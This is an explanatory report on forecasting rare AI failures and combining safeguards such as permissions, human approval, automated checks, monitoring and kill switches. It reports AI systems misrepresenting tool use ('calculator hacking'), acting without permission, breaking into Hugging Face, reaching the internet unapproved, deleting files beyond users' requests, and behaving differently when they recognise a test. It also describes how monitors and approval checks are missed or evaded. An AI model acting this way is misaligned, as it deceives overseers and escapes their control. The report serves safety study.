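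The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each of, say, 1,000 requests, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
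3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

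| Worst request in | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and forecast it separately.

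Researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, which is a form of misuse. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The average error was roughly a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

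A second experiment measured behavior closer to a real error. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had produced a misaligned choice. The model may also answer a multiple-choice question differently from how it would act at work.

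These experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Over that range, the real trend could easily bend away from a line fitted to ten points. Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would send the same kinds of requests after release as were used in the test.

### Making rare failures easier to find

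Testers can also use importance sampling, which means testing more heavily where failures are most likely and then adjusting the estimate to account for it. Suppose a model often fails on arithmetic problems containing the fraction 2/7, which appears in one problem in 20. If testers put it in half the problems, they will see ten times as many of these failures, so they count each one as a tenth of a failure.

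*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure rare failure rates with fewer tests. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take some 10 million random tests. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in a few kinds of problem. For one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one type of problem involved the fraction 2/7. Their program starts with random problems, identifies which details the failures share, and uses those details more often in the next round. In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as their program.

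The method also distinguished between models that would look equally good on an ordinary test. Two models that both answered more than 99.9% of one type of problem correctly had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the problems were school arithmetic, whose answers a computer can check. The team also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study, and a catastrophic error could easily fall into that group.

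Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They altered the model's activations to make bad answers common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They tested the method on harmful requests, flattery and invented facts.

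The researchers also found that an accurate estimate for one request may not apply to another that means the same thing. They had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the system. For one request about making a person feel inferior, the worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from about one in 7 million to one in 700. The experiments covered small models answering single questions, and the method requires access to a model's weights.

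*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of a rare event from the model's answers alone. The method divides the event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is one in a thousand. The method searches near the prompts that reached one level to find prompts that reach the next. The researchers used as few as 200 tests to estimate the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the method generates its prompts from random numbers, and the researchers warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

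### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use can get better test cases from that model's past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, deletes the last answer in each and has the new model write a replacement. Another model grades the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about the use of tools. The share of bad answers is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and the company can later compare it with the actual rate.

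The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. OpenAI says it now uses the method alongside its other checks before release.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute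 most of this error to differences between the test software and the live service, and say they have since fixed the difference they suspect mattered most.

The method also has the sample-size problem that the rule of three describes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in one million simulated conversations is about 10%. In a service with a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

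### When tests differ from use

All these estimates assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. If they don't, running more tests will make the estimate more precise but won't correct for the difference. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, where the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to another.

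An AI system's users and their requests may change within weeks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during a model's life than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A better model may also attract new uses. If improvements to a chatbot lead more people to ask it about drug doses, old conversations will contain too few such questions. The OpenAI study also excluded business accounts and companies that connect to the models through their own software, so its sample would not have included a hospital's medication agent.

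Error rates are also harder to estimate for agents. The usual calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this assumption does not hold when tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to complete a task, with a one-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous mistake at each step. If the steps are independent, about 1% of its tasks will contain such a mistake. But if the agent records the wrong weight for a patient at step 10, every later dose may be wrong, and testing the later steps separately would not reveal the error.

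Replaying an agent's work is also hard because files, websites and other programs have to respond to it. Giving an unreleased agent access to the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to imitate these tools, with data from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simplest imitations fooled a judge model, which had to tell them from real sessions, 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and other aids, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but staff writing code are a narrow group of users.

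A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, identifies the session as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in a safety test | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |

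The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but in the safety tests the researchers' monitor more often flagged this reasoning as affecting the model's decisions. If a model behaves better in tests, a million clean results would put an upper bound only on its error rate in tests. Replayed conversations reduce this problem considerably, since all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The problem remains for situations that have never occurred, because testers have to invent them.

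### Expert estimates and scenario models

When developers can't estimate from tests how often an error will happen, they can ask experts. Experts tend to give widely different answers to a single question such as "How likely is a catastrophe next year?", partly because they are imagining different events. With a scenario model, developers break the event into steps and ask about each one. The table shows an example, with made-up probabilities, for a dosing error that kills more than 50 patients in hospitals that share one medication agent.

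| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| An update gives the agent a deadly dosing rule this year | 1 in 50 |
| Tests before release miss it | 1 in 5 |
| Pharmacists approve the wrong doses | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody stops the agent before the 51st death | 1 in 4 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives one chance in 10,000 per year. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of three, the real figure is 81 times higher, or about one in 120. The experts could be off by a factor of three at every step without any of their answers looking unreasonable.

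Experts can also easily forget that the steps depend on one another. A dosing rule that is wrong only for patients with a rare kidney disease may get past both the tests and the pharmacists because the disease is rare. An expert who pictures a typical mistake will then underestimate the chance that the pharmacists miss this one.

The model also leaves out any cause of the disaster that nobody thought of, much as AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 apparently left out software faults. An unjustified precise figure, like the one in that fault tree, can look more scientific than "we don't know" while containing less information.

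Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first number they hear, and overestimate dangers that are easy to picture. A panel can reduce these problems if its members answer separately before they talk, give ranges with reasons, and answer practice questions with known answers. The organisers can then give more weight to the members who did well. But skill at these questions may not carry over to a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and experts who read the same papers may all make the same mistake.

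Researchers have begun to adapt such methods from other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, for use in AI, though Ziosi and colleagues describe their use for the most advanced systems as comparatively limited. The international report by Bengio and colleagues also drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show policymakers a range of possible outcomes.

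A scenario model is often more useful for finding the weakest estimate than for its final number. In the hospital example, the developer could plant 100 known dosing errors in trial versions of the agent and count how many the developer's tests miss. If they miss 40, the second probability should be 2 in 5, and the estimated risk doubles. The hospitals could test their pharmacists in a similar way, by putting wrong doses into a training copy of the ordering system on a busy afternoon.

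## Safeguards against errors and how they combine

Safeguards are measures that make an error less likely or less harmful. In the dosing scenario, the tests, the pharmacists and the means of stopping the agent are all safeguards. The table lists the main kinds, using the medication agent as the example.

| Safeguard | What it does | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Makes the agent less likely to misread "on hold" | Computing, and days to months of work | The agent meets a case unlike its training examples |
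| Limits on permissions | Keep the agent out of other wards' records | Some useful work becomes impossible | The agent does harm within the limits |
| Confirmation | Makes a large dose wait for a pharmacist | Staff time and delay | The pharmacist approves without looking |
| Isolated testing | Keeps mistakes in tests away from real patients | Engineering work and slower research | The isolation has a gap, or the test is unrealistic |
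| Monitoring | Alerts staff to a run of strange orders | More computing, and false alarms | The alert comes late or never |
| Staged release | Tries a new version on one ward first | Slower improvements elsewhere | The error is too rare to appear on one ward |
| Shutdown and rollback | Stop the agent or restore its last version | Staff must take over the work | The patient has already had the drug |

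### Further training

If training produces an agent that never attempts a dangerous order, the other safeguards have nothing to catch. OpenAI calls this kind of training the first line of defence, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company's September 2026 guidelines advise developers to clean up their training data and to stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task. Written rules cover only the situations their writers thought of, but a model that has learned to take care with irreversible actions may also do so in situations that nobody foresaw.

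In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks, because the model took actions without permission. The company turned the failures it had observed into tests and worked to reduce the model's tendency to take such actions. It found that improving the model's performance on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging, but the tests came from errors that OpenAI had already seen.

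Training can also hide a fault from the usual tests, as Dubiński and colleagues showed. Later training can undo a model's safety training, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, warns that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. A hospital that trains the medication agent further on its own records should therefore repeat the safety tests.

### Limits on permissions and isolated testing

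A limit enforced by ordinary code works regardless of what caused the error. If the agent has no access to another ward's orders, it can't change them, whether it has confused two surnames or ignored an instruction.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits on Codex, the company's coding agent, and the drawbacks of each. Codex can change most files in the project it is working on, but nothing outside it. It can read most of the computer because many programming tools would otherwise stop working, but this means files containing passwords or access keys may be readable. It has no network access, which prevents it from uploading private data but also from downloading software it needs. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do damage within these limits and relies on training to make that less likely.

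Users often loosen such limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written standing permissions for commands, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

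Developers also isolate the places where they train and test models, so that a mistake there doesn't harm anyone outside. OpenAI tightened this isolation after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the higher standards caused significant costs and delays, and that many research jobs had to wait for engineers to upgrade their environments. Isolation can also make a test less realistic. If the medication agent can't reach a laboratory system, testers won't learn what it does when the laboratory sends yesterday's results.

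### Asking a person first

Some actions are useful enough to allow but too dangerous for an agent to take without supervision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common solution in which the system blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The medication agent might be free to read a blood test, unable to order a dose above a fixed maximum, and required to get a pharmacist's approval before restarting a blood thinner.

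This works only if the pharmacist reads the request. Over-reliance on automation is the tendency to check a machine less carefully than its reliability warrants. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice did not eliminate it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that few people read or understand the permission screens they see when installing software. An agent's request is harder to judge because it may lack the information needed to assess it. "Stop the blood thinner" looks the same whether the patient's operation is tomorrow or the surgeon cancelled it an hour ago.

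The figures for coding agents are consistent with this research. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 article reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, since most are probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work, so they are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their attention.

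Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

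These testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the safeguard missed six out of seven dangerous commands, and it would have to perform far better in real use to be worth much.

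Reports from ordinary users suggest why attention fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script names the script but doesn't show what is in it.

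Asking users for approval less often doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some users wrote general rules in advance, such as always allowing one category of action and asking about another. They blocked fewer of the agent's unwanted actions than users who decided case by case. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under these rules, only 15 ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 when their rules required the agent to ask.

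*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns designers against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline. One person in the study refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The study suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. In the hospital, this would mean few requests, each stating the consequence, such as "This patient will have no protection against clots until Thursday."

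### Replacing the person with a program

Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, uses another model to assess the agent's riskier actions before they run. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers were given.

The check did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which usually does little harm because the agent can try something else.

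In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger correctly but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic considers the check substantially better for people who had switched off permission requests, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

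Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. Another model also graded the harm.

### Monitoring, staged release and shutdown

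If a dangerous action gets past these safeguards, someone has to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. Monitoring covers the first step. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

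OpenAI also ran its improved monitoring on the records of the July attack. The system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point in the records when the agents broke into Hugging Face. This resembles a regression test, because OpenAI already knew about the failure when it improved the system. The result shows that the company could probably catch a repeat, but it is weaker evidence that it could catch a different kind of attack.

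In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, although the amount varies between jobs, according to Help Net Security. The estimate excludes staff time and interruptions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

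Stopping the model takes much less time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November to halt research jobs. Within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction to stop a job, the model can produce no further output for it. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job it covers, so a fault interrupts research instead of leaving it unprotected. Control Room does not cover the models that the public uses, which OpenAI can take down in other ways.

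CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic system decides to stop the job. Under OpenAI's targets, the alert and the decision could take an hour. A medication agent that wrote one order a minute would write about 60 in that time, and eliminating the 35-second delay would prevent at most one more. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm.

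Staged release limits how many people an error can reach before anyone stops it. Anthropic released auto mode in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a research preview for one type of subscription. It became available to all users on 10 July and the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, though large business customers still had to opt in. Those months gave the company time to run its experiment and study real sessions. But a small first group can't rule out a very rare error. If the first ward processes 10,000 orders without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

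Shutdown and rollback can also cause harm. If a hospital stops an agent that manages drugs for 500 patients, some of those patients may be waiting for it to restart a blood thinner. The hospital needs a list of unfinished tasks and enough staff to take them over. A rollback needs similar care because the earlier version may have no record of what the newer one has done.

### Defence in depth

Since every safeguard can fail, developers use several, so that one can catch what another misses. This is called defence in depth. It helps less when the safeguards miss the same errors.

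Suppose an agent makes 1,000 dangerous errors and each of three safeguards misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one error in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses fall on the same errors. Each one still misses 100 errors, but 50 of these are errors that all three miss. The other 50 are scattered among the remaining 950, so the expected number that slip past all three by chance is

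950 × (50/950)³ ≈ 0.14.

About 50 errors, or one in 20, therefore get through. This is 50 times as many as before, although no safeguard has become worse when tested alone.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would also miss those 50 errors. A much worse one that missed half of all errors, but for unrelated reasons, would catch about 25 of them. Developers may therefore reduce the risk more by adding a different kind of safeguard than by improving one they already have.

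When several safeguards fail at the same time for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The safeguards may share a part, such as one power supply for both an alarm and its backup. Some cases may also be difficult for everyone, like the dosing rule for a rare kidney disease that both the tests and the pharmacists could miss.

Anthropic's experiment provides a rare measurement of this overlap, because the testers and the automated check were given the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%).

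If either safeguard could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have stopped about 90.5%. The difference is small here because the testers caught so few commands. More importantly, the testers did worst on the commands the check missed, although they caught only six of these, which is too few to measure the effect precisely.

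### Why similar models may miss the same errors

A developer might use one model to write drug orders, a second to review them and a third to grade the tests. If all three were trained on similar web pages, they may make the same mistake about a drug. If they were trained with the same scoring system, they may also favour the same kinds of answers. For example, if AllenAI had used GPT-4o to monitor OLMo 2 as well as to grade its training examples, GPT-4o would probably have approved some of the harmful answers it had graded too highly.

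Buying the second model from another company may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models' errors will be independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write programs to the same specification and ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some parts of the problem were hard for many of the programmers. Models built by rival companies may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same public text.

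Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked because they didn't depend on the software that contained the bug. A hospital could likewise set a maximum dose in the infusion pump that no model can change. The limit wouldn't catch a wrong dose below the maximum, but it would still work if every model in the hospital made the same mistake.

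Safeguards can also use different information from one another. If the pharmacist reads only the agent's summary, an omission in it misleads both of them. A pharmacist who also sees the laboratory result might notice the omission.

The people who test the safeguards should differ too. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack auto mode with artificial examples, then strengthened the check and had Apollo attack it again with examples Anthropic had never seen. The check now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of examples, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo and three other outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards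 would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. When several companies use the same assessor, however, a weakness it overlooks at one may also go unnoticed at another.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers test safeguards separately and together. Separate tests show which part is weak, while joint tests can reveal problems that arise only when the parts interact. A developer also has to record which errors each safeguard misses to measure how much those misses overlap. If three safeguards each miss 10% of errors, the share that gets past all three could be one in 1,000 or one in 20, depending on how often they miss the same ones.

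### OpenAI's four layers

In August 2026, OpenAI described three safeguards that reinforce one another: monitoring, alignment and security measures. By November it had reorganised them into four layers, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out:

- **Model alignment** is training that makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely.
- **Sandboxing** limits what a model can reach.
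- **Blocking safeguards** stop particular actions before they take effect.
- **Monitoring** detects trouble so that people or other systems can intervene.

OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves from training to public use, and requires a safety review before each new stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Where OpenAI puts more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | An isolated environment with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring |
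| Internal use | Wider internet access and company systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Users' own computers, files and services | Alignment and system-level controls |

The shift occurs because a new model's tendencies are uncertain, and OpenAI restricts it heavily while gathering evidence about them. But a model in a sealed environment can't do much useful work. According to a summary of the policy by IT之家, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI's employees let models use the internet, the messaging service Slack and the company's code. When models have this access, OpenAI has to depend more on them acting as intended and on controls that can block a leak.

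These layers are not fully independent. OpenAI says that monitoring works better on a model that is open about what it is doing than on one that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. A mistake in training could therefore weaken two layers at once, by making a model both more likely to cause harm and harder to monitor.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, after the company paused its long-task model in July. He welcomed the pause and the extra safeguards, but did not think monitoring was a lasting solution for a model that gets around restrictions to finish its work, because such a model will also get better at getting around them. He argued that fixing each incident separately leaves the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this objection by requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout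 training. But the plan also gives alignment more weight as a model reaches more people, and developers can't yet inspect a model's tendencies as directly as they can check its access to files.

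## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to release

Even good safeguards leave some risk, which engineers call residual risk. Before a release, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have stated in numbers how much risk they will accept. AI developers mostly write their own standards, which describe what a model can do but rarely set a limit on how often it may cause harm.

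### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

The FAA's rule that a catastrophic failure on an airliner must be "extremely improbable" comes with guidance that puts this at about one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived the figure from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. The regulators then assumed that a new design has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and shared the risk equally among them:

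10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

The figure of 100 was admittedly arbitrary. The target works best for parts whose failure rates engineers can measure. Nobody can show by testing that a complex program meets the target, so manufacturers develop software under a process that becomes stricter as the consequences of failure get worse.

Anyone copying the figure into an AI policy would have to choose the unit carefully. A chatbot that handles a billion requests a day and makes one catastrophic error per billion requests would cause an average of one catastrophe a day.

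Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets two risk levels for accidents at a nuclear site. A new plant should not exceed the upper level, and inspectors generally stop asking for improvements once the risk falls to the much lower one. For someone living nearby, the yearly chance of dying in an accident should be below one in 10,000 and ideally below one in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, the levels are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year. For industry in general, the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it happening is more than one in 5,000 a year.

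The estimated risk of a deadly dosing rule in hospitals that share a medication agent, one in 10,000 a year, would meet that last standard. But if the experts were too optimistic by a factor of three at each step, the true risk would be one in 120 a year, far above the limit. A numerical limit is of little use when plausible values for the risk fall on both sides of it.

British law requires employers to keep reducing a tolerable risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

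Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million a year and would cut the chance of a dosing accident that kills 60 people by 90%, and the hospitals value each life saved at £2 million. If the chance without the safeguard is one in 10,000 a year, the safeguard saves an average of 60 × 0.00009 = 0.0054 lives a year, worth about £11,000, and the hospitals can reasonably refuse it. If the chance is one in 120, it saves 0.45 lives a year, worth £900,000. The cost is then only about twice the benefit, and the hospitals should probably pay.

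David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company in 2026, wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he argued that developers need layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning so that an occasional human error does not lead to disaster. He thought OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without enough care. The comparison has a limit, since nuclear engineers can calculate how often a pump will fail from the records of thousands of similar pumps, but redundancy and careful planning don't require such figures.

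### Capability thresholds

Developers can rarely estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so they use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

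A developer can set a capability threshold before it has a model to sell, and testers can check whether a model has crossed it without guessing how many people might die. The threshold also takes effect before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused some of the work on the model. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to cross the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

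Treating "we can't rule it out" as "yes" is sensible because testers may miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI regards any single round of test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. This rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in aviation.

The same episode shows how thresholds can fail. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It announced the rewrite only on 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. When a safeguard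 depends on the developer's estimate of a model's ability, the safeguard is not applied if that estimate is too low.

Thresholds also miss most errors that come from a lack of ability, such as the medication agent's dosing mistakes.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. The idea is attractive for judging misuse. If a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, withholding a new model protects few people and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

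The result depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI compares the biological and chemical help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, a fixed baseline. But its framework also lets it consider what other developers have released when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

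These conditions guard against the simplest kind of race to the bottom, but they don't prevent a slow one. Suppose each developer may increase the existing risk by up to 10% when it releases a system. After ten releases, the total could reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original risk, even though every developer followed the rule. A fixed baseline or a limit on the total would reveal the rise, but neither is easy to enforce when several companies share the total and no regulator divides it among them.

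The comparison with rivals is also much less convincing for errors than for misuse. If one company's medication agent kills ten patients a year in its hospitals, and a second company's agent kills nine a year in other hospitals, 19 patients die each year. The second agent reduces harm only if it replaces something worse, such as the first agent or tired staff who would have made more mistakes. A developer that uses existing errors to excuse its own should therefore show what its system will replace.

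### What three safety frameworks commit developers to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks. In an early comparison of three such policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing non-profit METR, found that they set conditions for halting development and release if safeguards were insufficient. The table compares the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

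| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 |
| What triggers action | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Capability thresholds, and a risk report every three to six months | "Critical capability levels" in areas including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
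| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff and, in some cases, outside reviewers | The teams that prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| If safeguards fall short | No release at High, and no further development at Critical | Delay only if the company has a significant lead | No release until the safety case is adequate |
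| Misalignment | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber ability | Assessment of whether models could carry out damaging sabotage | Exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control |

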